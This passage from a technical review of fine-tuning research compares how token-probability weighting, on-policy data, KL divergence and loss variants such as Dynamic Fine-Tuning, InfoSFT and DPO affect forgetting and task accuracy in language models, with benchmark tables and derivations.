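| Qwen3 4B | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| GLM4 9B | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 |

The entropy-adaptive models scored at most one point lower on mathematics. Results were similar for medical questions and tool use, although on tool use the method prevented less than half of the forgetting.

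These experiments also compared how well entropy and probability identify harmful tokens. Two methods that give less weight to every unlikely token, regardless of entropy, caused more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons. This is evidence against the claim that all unlikely tokens are equally harmful.

Low-entropy tokens can also carry useful information. When Diao and colleagues masked the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, Qwen3 4B scored 65.6 on mathematics, below its score of 68.3 before fine-tuning. Their weighted method scored 69.3. Suppressing conflicts is the wrong approach when developers want to correct mistakes the model is confident about, and they acknowledge that their method would preserve such mistakes.

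### Training on the model's own answers

If unlikely tokens cause forgetting, a model should forget less when it trains on its own answers, because sampling leaves out most of those tokens. Wu and colleagues tested this by generating up to 32 answers to each question and keeping only correct ones. For Llama 3 8B, the average perplexity on MBPP was 4.83 for the reference answers and 1.16 for its own. Its performance on other tasks rose 3.1% after training on its own answers and fell 34.7% after training on the reference answers. Gemma 2 2B still lost 8.1% after training on its own answers, compared with 38.2% for the reference answers.

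*Retaining by Doing* reached a different result with a similar method. It sampled five answers per question from the original model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two passes through the data. For comparison, it also trained on answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows how many percentage points two small models lost, on average, on tasks other than the training task.

| Model and training task | Own answers | Answers from the 70B model | Reinforcement learning |
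|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction following | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, general knowledge | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, arithmetic | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, instruction following | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, general knowledge | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, arithmetic | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

In three of the six comparisons, the model forgot more after training on its own answers than on the larger model's. Very unlikely tokens should be rare in a model's own answers, so they are probably not necessary for severe forgetting. The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement with Wu and colleagues, because these two models trained at five times the rate used in their main MBPP runs.

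In the same experiments, supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting when the model generated new answers at the start of each epoch, and it still reached a similar accuracy on the training task. Repeated training on a fixed set of answers may cause more forgetting because it drives their probabilities towards 1, even if they started out plausible.

### The total shift in the model's predictions

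Forgetting may depend on how far training moves the model's predictions overall, whichever tokens are responsible. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measure this shift with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. At a single position it is

KL = Σ p₀ log(p₀ / p)

where p₀ is a token's probability before training, p is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all tokens. Shenfeld and colleagues average the divergence over inputs from the new task, so the calculation needs no data from the abilities the model might lose.

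Both unlikely and likely tokens can cause a large shift in a model's output distribution. If training raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 and the other tokens' probabilities shrink in proportion, the KL divergence is 0.64. Raising a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.99 gives 1.61. A model that trains repeatedly on its own answers could therefore shift a long way without training on a very unlikely token.

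Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with many settings for each. Supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning at the same accuracy on the new task. The KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. A variant of reinforcement learning that trained only on freshly sampled correct answers, without negative updates, behaved much like the full method. This suggests that the benefit comes from on-policy data.

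A smaller experiment separates the total shift from token rarity more clearly. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognise items of clothing and label handwritten digits. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and during pretraining they picked one of the five correct labels at random, so each should have had a probability of about 0.2 when further training began. Further training on the digits alone made the network forget the clothing.

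In one version of supervised fine-tuning, every even digit had the label 0 and every odd digit had the label 1. In another, the researchers chose labels to minimise the KL divergence, which amounts to drawing from the correct labels in proportion to the original network's probabilities for them. The first version caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, and the second caused less.

The labels were about equally likely in both versions, so their individual gradients should have had similar sizes at the start. But varied labels pull the network in different directions, so their gradients cancel, while a constant label pulls it the same way every time. The network therefore forgot without any very unlikely outputs, and the amount depended on how the updates added up. Across all the training methods in this experiment, the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting,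 compared with 34% to 58% for measures of weight change.

*Retaining by Doing* found a weaker relationship. The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so KL divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Training Qwen 2.5 1.5B on its own arithmetic answers produced a slightly larger KL divergence than training it on the 70B model's answers, but caused 10 points less forgetting.

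Penalizing the KL divergence has also had mixed results. Diao and colleagues found that the penalty reduced the loss for Qwen3 4B from 4.6 points to 1.5, but slightly increased the losses for the other two models. Zhu and colleagues found that it barely protected instruction following. A penalty can fail because it is too weak to prevent the shift, so these results are only modest evidence against the account.

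Token rarity and total shift are often compatible explanations, because training on an unlikely token until it becomes probable always causes a large shift. Masking and clipping reduce both the effect of unlikely tokens and the total shift. But the explanations differ on confident conflicts. In the two contexts described earlier, raising the training token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 gives the same KL divergence of 0.64, whether the other tokens' probability was concentrated or spread out. If only the total shift mattered, both changes should cause equal forgetting, but Diao and colleagues would expect more forgetting where the probability was concentrated. An experiment that matched the shifts in this way could decide between the two explanations.

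Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why a shift on the new task should damage older abilities.

### Learning a teacher's style

Fine-tuning may cause forgetting partly by training a model to match a teacher's preferred wording. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* that this can happen even if every training answer is correct. Their model is a simple classifier that chooses between two meanings, each of which it can express with several equivalent tokens, such as "4" and "four" for the answer to 2 + 2.

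At the start, the classifier makes no mistakes on an earlier task and has no preference among tokens with the same meaning. The teacher for the next task favours particular tokens, more strongly for one meaning than for the other. Supervised fine-tuning raises the score of a favoured token on inputs that resemble those in the new task. The classifier chooses the token with the highest score, so it can choose a strongly favoured token even where the other meaning is correct, which causes errors on the earlier task.

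Reinforcement learning rewards both "4" and "four", so in this model it creates no preference between them and causes no errors. The proof uses the average update over all possible examples, which rules out a few unlucky samples with large gradients as the cause. The proof also doesn't require very unlikely tokens, because a correct token can start with a probability close to one half if each meaning has only two equivalent tokens.

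The result shows that neither rarity nor sampling noise is necessary for forgetting, but it does not show how much of the forgetting in language models comes from style. The proof covers a linear classifier with fixed representations of its inputs, guarantees the damage only for a limited period of training, and assumes exact gradients for reinforcement learning.

In real training data, style and rarity are hard to separate because an unfamiliar style makes many tokens unlikely. Wu and colleagues came closest to testing them separately when they asked each model to rewrite the reference answers in its own words. For Llama 3 8B on MATH, rewriting reduced average perplexity only from 2.45 to 2.11 but reduced forgetting from 14.1% to 1.1%, which suggests that style may matter apart from token probability. But the perplexity of the rewritten answers varied widely, so a few extreme cases may have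 raised the average and hidden a larger improvement in the rest.

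## When does giving unlikely tokens less weight help, and when does it hurt?

Giving unlikely tokens less weight tends to help when the model already knows the subject and the training answers contain errors or arbitrary wording. It tends to hurt when the unlikely tokens contain what the model is supposed to learn, such as new facts, a new language or an unfamiliar answer format.

Researchers developed token masking and clipping mainly to limit forgetting. Related methods change the loss to improve performance on the training task itself. Most of them start from a comparison between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

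### Supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy gradient is the average of

reward × ∇ log p

over answers that the model generates, where p is the probability of the generated answer. *On the Generalization of SFT* rewrites the gradient of supervised fine-tuning in this form. The supervised gradient is ∇ log p for one expert answer, which a model generating its own answers would produce with probability p. For the average to equal the supervised gradient, the reward must therefore satisfy

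p × reward × ∇ log p = ∇ log p

The implicit reward is then 1/p for an expert answer with probability p, and zero for every other answer (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026, *InfoSFT*). An expert answer with a probability of 0.5 has a reward of 2, and one with a probability of 0.0001 has a reward of 10,000.

*On the Generalization of SFT* concludes that unlikely answers cause disproportionately large gradients and unstable training. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, go further and describe a "gradient explosion". The derivation doesn't support this, because the factor p on the left cancels the 1/p in the reward. If the gradient were estimated by sampling from the model, an answer with a probability of 0.0001 would be drawn about once in 10,000 samples, and would then contribute 10,000 times its ordinary gradient. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this by taking the answer directly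 from the dataset, so the softmax limit on each token's gradient still applies.

The derivation correctly shows that supervised fine-tuning gives unlikely answers relatively more weight than reinforcement learning does. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the average gradient in reinforcement learning keeps a factor of p, the answer's probability, which supervised fine-tuning omits.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

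Dynamic Fine-Tuning, the method that *On the Generalization of SFT* proposes, cancels the implicit 1/p by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability:

loss = −sg(p) × log p

Here, sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means training treats this copy of p as a constant. The gradient is therefore −p × ∇ log p, which equals −∇p, so Dynamic Fine-Tuning has the same gradient as a loss of −p.

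The table shows how strongly three losses push up the logit of the training token. The last loss gives no weight to tokens with a probability below 0.2.

| Probability of the training token | −log p | −p | Thresholded −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000999 | 0 |

When the loss is −p, the update to a token's logit is largest at a probability of 0.5 and nearly zero for very unlikely tokens. Suppose a model has only two possible outputs, and each training step moves the logits by 0.1 times the gradient. Raising an output's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 would take about 40 steps with −log p and about 5,000 with −p.

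*On the Generalization of SFT* trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions, and each had a higher average score after Dynamic Fine-Tuning than after ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Math 7B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 21.3 to 37.2 with Dynamic Fine-Tuning and to 23.6 with ordinary fine-tuning.

The derivation applies to whole answers, but the successful method weights individual tokens. When the same experimenters weighted each answer by its overall probability, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B scored 15.8, slightly below its score of 15.9 before training. Weighting each token instead raised the score to 31.6. The probability of a long answer is too small to be a useful weight. Because whole-answer weighting follows most directly from the derivation but failed, the success of token weights is weak evidence for the theory.

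Researchers had made the same trade-off years earlier. Generalised cross-entropy, a 2018 loss for classifiers whose training labels are partly wrong, lies between −log p and −p, so it gives unlikely labels less weight than −log p does. Loss truncation, a 2020 method for text generation, drops the training examples with the highest loss.

Focal loss, which dates from 2017, instead gives likely tokens less weight by multiplying −log p by a power of 1 − p. With a power of 2, the push on a token with a probability of 0.9 shrinks from 0.1 to 0.003, while the push on a token with a probability of 0.001 stays close to 1. *On the Generalization of SFT* argues that the approach has changed because underfitting used to be the main problem, whereas large language models are more prone to memorising their training data.

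### Strong and weak base models

The main evidence against a single best loss comes from *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 8 models on 27 benchmarks in 7 domains. It found that −p works better than −log p when the base model is already strong in a domain, and worse when it is weak. It estimated a model's strength by averaging the probabilities the model gave to the training tokens before fine-tuning.

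The three main tasks were mathematics, medical questions and puzzles about words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. The table shows average benchmark scores for mathematics and medicine, and the percentage of puzzles solved exactly.

| Task | Model | Average token probability | Score with −log p | Score with −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
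| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.59 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Medicine | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.07 | 35.2 | 0.0 |
| Puzzles | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Llama 3.1 8B was tested on all three tasks, so a change of model alone does not explain the reversal. The exact scores on the puzzles depend heavily on Qwen2.5 7B, because the other three models solved at most 1.3% with either loss. But training with −p also made the models' answers less similar to the correct ones than before training. For Qwen2.5 7B, a measure of text similarity fell from 44.9 to 10.2 with −p and rose to 82.5 with −log p.

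Other domains followed the same pattern. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which already knew a lot about programming, averaged 77.8 on code benchmarks after training with −p and 74.7 with −log p. In seven languages with little training data, including Swahili and Yoruba, −log p did better. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 16.1 with −log p and 11.5 with −p, and Qwen2.5 7B averaged 16.2 with −log p and 13.3 with −p.

Li and colleagues also compared the losses on general instruction following in three sizes of Qwen2.5. The model trained with −p won 41.0% of comparisons against the model trained with −log p at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. They trained the largest model at one-fiftieth of the smallest model's learning rate, so size may not explain the whole trend, although they present this as a test of model size alone.

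A further experiment shows that unlikely tokens worsened the results of −log p in mathematics. When Li and colleagues ignored tokens with a probability below 0.2 and kept −log p for the rest, Qwen2.5-Math 7B scored 38.2, slightly more than with −p. For Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, training on only the most probable 10% of tokens gave the best results under all three losses they compared. The model already predicted those tokens well, so much of the improvement may have come from reinforcing existing behaviour rather than teaching new mathematics.

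They also varied the loss gradually, using the family

loss = (1 − pᵃ) / a

which approaches −log p as a approaches 0 and has the same gradient as −p when a is 1. In mathematics, accuracy rose until a was about 1 and then stayed roughly level. On the puzzles, it was highest at 0.1, the smallest value they tried, and fell quickly as a approached 1.

### Errors and new information

A low probability can mean that the training token is wrong or that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. A weight based only on the model's probability treats both cases alike, as Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*.

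Suppose 100 of 10,000 training tokens are wrong, and a strong model and a weak model both give all 100 a low probability. The strong model might also give low probabilities to 50 correct tokens, so two-thirds of its unlikely tokens would be wrong. The weak model might give low probabilities to 5,000 correct tokens, so only 2% of its unlikely tokens would be wrong. Giving unlikely tokens less weight would mostly keep the strong model from learning errors, but it would mostly reduce what the weak model learns from correct tokens.

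Li and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Qwen2.5 14B answered 82% correctly before training. With clean labels, it reached 95.0% after training with −log p and 93.4% with −p. After they added a small number of wrong labels, training with −log p lowered accuracy to 27.0%, while training with −p still raised it to 91.6%.

The paper classifies the clean test as "weak" and the noisy test as "strong", although both used the same model and questions, so the distinction here reflects the quality of the labels rather than the model's ability. Its theory also depends on label quality. The paper proves, under simplified conditions, that −p initially reduces a strong model's error faster than −log p does, but the proof requires enough of the training labels to be wrong. If every label is correct, the same calculation favours −log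 p for strong models too.

The clearest evidence that unlikely tokens can carry essential information comes from teaching models invented facts. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the biographies of 200 fictional authors, which the models could not have known beforehand. Qwen3 4B answered 53.5% of multiple-choice questions about the authors correctly before training, 83.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 55.8% after Dynamic Fine-Tuning. It learned almost nothing when tokens above a loss threshold were masked, scoring 53.8%. But both methods reduced forgetting. The average score on four general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points after ordinary fine-tuning and by 1.1 after Dynamic Fine-Tuning, and rose by 0.6 with masking.

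*On the Generalization of SFT* reports a similar failure on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered it to 30.1%.

Prashant and colleagues reduced forgetting by adjusting the learning rate instead of giving unlikely tokens less weight within a batch. They made the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the recent average loss, so the model takes smaller steps while the loss is high. With this method, Qwen3 4B answered 83.3% of the author questions correctly and gained 0.1 points on the general benchmarks. A small fixed learning rate limited forgetting to 1.5 points, but accuracy on the author questions reached only 65.8%.

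A model can also be good at a subject but assign low probability to the format of the answers it is trained on. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model that separates its reasoning from its final answer. The trained model's accuracy on AMC competition problems was 43.7% before this training, 52.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 38.1% after Dynamic Fine-Tuning. They attribute the difference to the unlikely tokens that mark the new format, because Dynamic Fine-Tuning gives those tokens very little weight.

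But format doesn't explain every exception. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on two mathematics datasets. On NuminaMath, the model scored 37.3 with −p and 23.9 with −log p, as Li and colleagues would predict. On OpenR1, a set of reasoning examples, it did better with −log p, scoring 40.6 against 32.2 with −p. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, also trained on OpenR1, scored 39.0 with −p and 19.7 with −log p. So a stronger base model doesn't always benefit more from −p.

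### Better answers or less random ones?

Part of Dynamic Fine-Tuning's advantage in mathematics may come from the test method. *On the Generalization of SFT* tested models at a temperature of 1.0, which means they picked each token at random according to its probability. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one token makes fewer random mistakes this way, even if its preferred answers are no better.

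Sabbaghi and colleagues repeated the comparison at a temperature of 0, at which the model always chooses the most probable token. Two of the three models scored higher on the MATH500 benchmark after ordinary fine-tuning than after Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B scored 61.6 after ordinary fine-tuning and 59.2 after Dynamic Fine-Tuning, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.0 and 15.5, respectively. Qwen2.5-Math 7B still scored higher after Dynamic Fine-Tuning, at 65.4 compared with 53.4.

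They also found that the entropy of the smaller Qwen model's predictions fell towards zero during Dynamic Fine-Tuning. The lower entropy leaves less variety for later reinforcement learning, which depends on finding some good answers among many attempts. With eight attempts at each MATH500 problem, Llama solved 57.4% of the problems at least once after ordinary fine-tuning and 29.6% after Dynamic Fine-Tuning.

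The difference in temperature is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. After Dynamic Fine-Tuning, Llama scored 27.4 in the original study but only 15.5 in the repeat, even though the repeat chose the most probable token, which usually helps on mathematics problems. The repeat also used half the learning rate, which may account for some of the difference.

Temperature also affects the comparison between strong and weak domains. Li and colleagues tested models on mathematics at a temperature of 1.0 but on medicine and puzzles at 0, so some of the advantage of −p in mathematics could come from less random output. Temperature cannot explain why −p failed so badly on the puzzles, or why wrong labels did so much more damage under −log p.

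### Anchoring the model

Dynamic Fine-Tuning can reinforce its own preferences. As a token's probability rises, its weight rises too, so training increasingly concentrates on tokens the model already favours. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, argue that this process makes the model drift too far from its starting point. Their method adds a penalty on the KL divergence from the base model:

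loss = −sg(p) × log p + λ × KL

In the main experiments, λ was 0.05. The table gives average scores on each group of benchmarks.

| Task, model and number of examples | Before training | Ordinary | Dynamic | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, Llama 2 7B, 10,000 | 31.4 | 33.4 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B, 100,000 | 12.6 | 19.2 | 26.0 | 30.5 |
| Code, Llama 2 7B, 10,000 | 20.3 | 26.4 | 19.8 | 27.0 |

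Anchoring fixed Dynamic Fine-Tuning's failures in medicine and code. Its advantage in mathematics was less consistent, and the two methods performed about equally with 30,000 examples. In another comparison, Zhu and colleagues report a lower medical score of 26.0 for Dynamic Fine-Tuning, but both scores are below the score before training.

Adding the penalty to ordinary fine-tuning without the probability weights reduced the medical score from 33.4 to 31.0, so the large gain required both. The anchored model scored slightly lower, at 40.0, when trained on 100,000 medical examples instead of 10,000. This suggests that the method mostly brought out medical knowledge Llama already had, since ten times as many examples should have taught it more new facts.

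Anchoring requires a second copy of the model, which increased memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes. A LoRA version avoided the second copy and used 41 gigabytes, but its medical score was 39.5.

### Choosing which tokens to emphasise

Group Fine-Tuning, the method of Gan and colleagues, changes the implicit reward from 1/p to 1, as Dynamic Fine-Tuning does, but only for tokens below a probability threshold. Other tokens keep the 1/p reward of ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy was highest with a threshold of about 0.7. Lower thresholds made training less stable, and higher ones slowed learning.

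InfoSFT, from Sabbaghi and colleagues, gives the most weight to tokens of middling probability. It starts from the idea that an expert could have written several good answers, so training should not push the one in the dataset all the way to a probability of 1. For a fixed amount of change to the model, they show that the best update moves an answer's probability towards the probability the expert would have given it. Since that number is unknown, they replace it with a constant of 0.93, based on models' average confidence in their own correct answers. The resulting weight is

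weight = p × [log(0.93/0.07) − log(p/(1 − p))]

or zero if the expression is negative. The table compares the weights that the methods apply to the ordinary gradient of a training token.

| Token probability | Ordinary | Dynamic | Group Fine-Tuning | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.29 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
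| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |

Limiting the weight of unlikely tokens contributed to Group Fine-Tuning's headline results, but less than the additional answers and scores did. For each question, the method trains on one expert answer, three answers from a larger model and four of the model's own, and weights them by how well they score relative to one another. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, limiting the token weights alone raised the score on the MATH benchmark from 60.7 to 63.9, comparing groups of answers alone raised it to 66.0, and doing both raised it to 70.5.

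Group Fine-Tuning also reduced forgetting. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct lost 7.6 points on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 after Group Fine-Tuning. Giving unlikely tokens less weight may explain only part of this difference, because training on a model's own answers can also reduce forgetting.

InfoSFT changes only the weights, so its results are easier to interpret. On MATH500 at a temperature of 0, it outperformed ordinary fine-tuning and Dynamic Fine-Tuning for all three models, scoring 66.2 and 69.7 with the two Qwen models and 27.8 with Llama. Sabbaghi and colleagues also prove that InfoSFT improves on both methods if the model gives each training answer a probability of no more than about 0.13. In practice, the weight peaks at a probability of about 0.57, so the proof doesn't cover the tokens that InfoSFT weights most heavily.

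InfoSFT still gives very unlikely tokens little weight. When used to train on the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning traces, it scored 47.5 on AMC, compared with 38.1 for Dynamic Fine-Tuning and 52.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore tried one pass of ordinary fine-tuning, to make the new format more probable, followed by one pass of InfoSFT. The resulting model solved 50.0% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 43.3% after two passes of ordinary fine-tuning. That is a difference of only two problems out of 30, and ordinary fine-tuning remained better on AMC.

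Xie and colleagues use a teacher model to provide information that the student's own probabilities lack. When the student gives the training token a low probability, their method gives that token less weight and trains the student towards a blend of its own predictions and the teacher's. If the teacher gives the token a high probability, the student can still learn it. Their method had the highest average score in all ten combinations of model and dataset tested. For Qwen2.5-Math 7B on OpenR1, where −p had failed, it scored 49.5. Ordinary distillation, which trains the student directly on the teacher's predictions, scored 47.4, so most of the improvement in that case came from having a teacher. On NuminaMath, their method scored 39.5, compared with 25.8 for distillation.

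## What happens when training lowers the probability of an output that is already unlikely?

When training lowers the probability of an already unlikely output, that probability falls very little in absolute terms because it was already close to zero. The probabilities of other outputs change more. The model's most likely output usually gains probability, mostly from outputs that training did not target, which may include good answers.

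### Why lowering has no stopping point

Raising log p is self-limiting because the upward push on the output's own logit is 1 − p, which shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. The loss, −log p, also reaches its minimum at p = 1.

A negative update pushes down the output's logit with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the output's probability. As p falls towards zero, the push grows towards 1 and stays close to it. Training minimises log p, which has no minimum. Halving p always lowers log p by 0.69, whether p starts at 0.5 or at one in a billion.

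Suppose a model gives four outputs, A to D, probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.099 and 0.001, and each training step changes the logits by the full gradient (a step of size 1). Ten steps that raise log p for D increase its probability from 0.001 to 0.86, and the size of the gradient on its logit falls from 0.999 to 0.14. Ten steps that lower log p for D reduce its probability to about 10⁻¹¹, but the size of the gradient is still about 1, and each further step divides the probability by about 7. Fine-tuning usually takes much smaller steps, so the same changes would need many more updates.

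The basic objective does not stop this process, so developers have to, for example by ending training early or by using a method such as DPO, whose updates shrink as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Plain gradient ascent, as used in unlearning, does not shrink its updates in this way.

### Where the probability goes

A step against D lowers D's logit by 0.999. It also raises the logits of the other outputs in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.60 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.099 for C. The table compares the resulting probabilities with those produced by steps against other outputs.

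| Training | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| One step against D | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.068 | 0.0002 |
| Five steps against D | 0.97 | 0.026 | 0.004 | 0.0000002 |
| One step against C | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.026 | 0.0007 |
| One step against A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.119 | 0.0011 |

One step against D raises A's probability by 0.08. D's probability was only 0.001, so most of that gain came from B and C. By contrast, a step against A lowers only A's probability and raises those of the other three outputs.

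The difference comes from the softmax. It multiplies each output's probability by e raised to the change in its logit, then divides by the average of these factors, weighted by probability. An output therefore gains only if its factor is above the average. For a small step, an output other than the target gains if its probability p satisfies

p > Σp² − p of the target

where Σp² adds up the squared probabilities of all the outputs. It is 0.46 in this example. When D is the target, an output needs a probability above 0.459 to gain, and only A qualifies. When A is the target, the right-hand side is negative, so every other output gains.

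The threshold rises as the model concentrates its probability on fewer outputs, and falls as the target becomes more probable. The fewest alternatives therefore gain probability when training suppresses an unlikely output while the model is confident in another.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland named this pattern the squeezing effect and analysed it in multiclass logistic regression, a classifier that computes its logits as weighted sums of input features. They assume that training changes only the weights and takes one plain gradient step against one label for one input. The logits then change by the gradient multiplied by the learning rate and the squared length of the feature vector. In the four-output example, the learning rate times the squared length is 1.

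Under these assumptions, they prove that the target's probability always falls and that the probability of the most likely remaining output always rises. This happens because the target's logit is the only one to fall, while the logit of the most likely remaining output rises the most. Whatever the step size, the change in the target's logit is therefore below the average change, and the change in the other output's logit is above it.

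Their other conclusions are trends without a general proof. Likely outputs tend to gain probability, while unlikely ones tend to lose it. When one output has most of the probability, all the others tend to become less likely. A larger learning rate or a longer feature list strengthens these effects.

Ren and Sutherland describe the lost probability as going largely to the top output, which is stronger than they prove. By their calculation, if all outputs start out equally likely, the target's lost probability spreads evenly over the rest. They also suggest that the top output gains more when the target is less likely, but the four-output example contradicts this as a general rule. A step against C raises A to 0.71, while a step against D raises it only to 0.68. The source of A's gain does change with the target. About two-thirds of the gain comes from C when C is the target, but only about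 1% comes from D when D is the target.

A classifier with 50 classes and a learning rate of 0.5 illustrates the effect. When every class started with a probability of about 0.02, a training step that lowered the probability of one class spread that probability evenly over the others. The result changed when the classifier started with high confidence in classes 5 to 11. A step against class 11, the most likely, mainly raised classes 6, 9 and 10. But a step against class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, sharply raised class 11 and lowered all the others, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was clearer with 1,000 classes. These runs use the same equations as the proof, so they cannot show that language models behave the same way.

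The change in probability can also be tiny. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), which proposes a way to weaken negative updates on very unlikely responses, repeated the logistic regression test and reported a maximum change of about 0.000003, possibly because an output that already has nearly all the probability can gain very little more.

Log-likelihoods can still fall a long way in such cases. In the earlier three-output example, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.0199 and 0.0001, one step of size 1 against the third output raises the first output's probability by only 0.012 but cuts the second's from 0.0199 to 0.0077, which lowers its log-likelihood by 0.95. An experiment that tracks log-likelihoods can therefore record large drops even if the model would answer much as it did before.

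### What happened in language models

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models during DPO. They trained the models on fixed pairs of chosen and rejected responses from the public datasets Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. Many of these off-policy responses were probably unlikely under the model being trained.

They tracked the log-likelihoods of several kinds of response:

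- the chosen and rejected responses
- versions of each that ChatGPT had rewritten, keeping either the meaning or the format
- chosen responses to other questions
- unrelated English sentences
- shuffled or random words

All of the responses became less likely during training, although the chosen ones often became more likely at first. The differences in how fast they fell matched DPO's direct pushes. Chosen responses fell more slowly than their rewritten versions, and rejected responses fell faster than theirs. The gap between chosen and rejected responses therefore widened in favor of the chosen ones, even as both lost probability.

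To find out where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland gave the model the text before each position in a chosen response and recorded the log-probability of its top-ranked next token. The sum across positions rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. By comparison, ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-likelihood of the chosen responses from −130 to −90. In the later thesis, Ren reports a similar rise when random words replaced the beginning of the response, so the effect was not confined to text resembling the training data.

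This measurement shows that the model's predictions became more concentrated, as expected from squeezing. It does not show that any particular answer became more common, because the top-ranked token can change during training and the recorded tokens may not form a sentence. The total also rises during ordinary fine-tuning, though more slowly, so negative updates are not the only possible cause.

Another comparison supports the theory more specifically. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO after zero, one or ten passes of ordinary fine-tuning, and the tracked responses lost probability faster under DPO when the earlier fine-tuning was longer. Longer fine-tuning makes predictions more concentrated and rejected responses even less likely, and both changes should strengthen squeezing. Even shuffled and random words lost probability much faster under DPO than under ordinary fine-tuning at the same learning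 rate.

DPO makes smaller updates as the model gets better at separating the chosen answer from the rejected one, but this may not prevent squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, links squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. The loss on these pairs is small, but the paper argues that training often still pushes the rejected answer down too strongly.

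Ren and Sutherland also suggest that squeezing makes models repeat themselves, since a model with very concentrated predictions can get stuck on a few phrases. In one of their examples, a model thanks the user over and over. They don't report how often this behaviour occurred.

### Making the rejected answers more likely first

If the harm comes from suppressing unlikely answers, making those answers more likely beforehand should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tested this by fine-tuning Qwen1.5 1.8B on both the chosen and the rejected responses before running DPO as usual. They fine-tuned the baseline model on only the chosen responses before DPO.

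The results matched the prediction. Other responses lost probability more slowly during DPO. On Anthropic-HH, the total for the top-ranked tokens dropped when DPO began and finished well below the baseline's.

Two other models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, then compared answers to up to 1,000 test questions. The table shows how often each judge preferred the answers from the model trained on both responses.

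| Passes of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Training on the rejected responses made the model slightly worse before DPO but gave it an advantage afterwards, though the two judges disagreed about how large. The comparison left out badly degenerated answers, such as endless repetition, which squeezing might be expected to cause.

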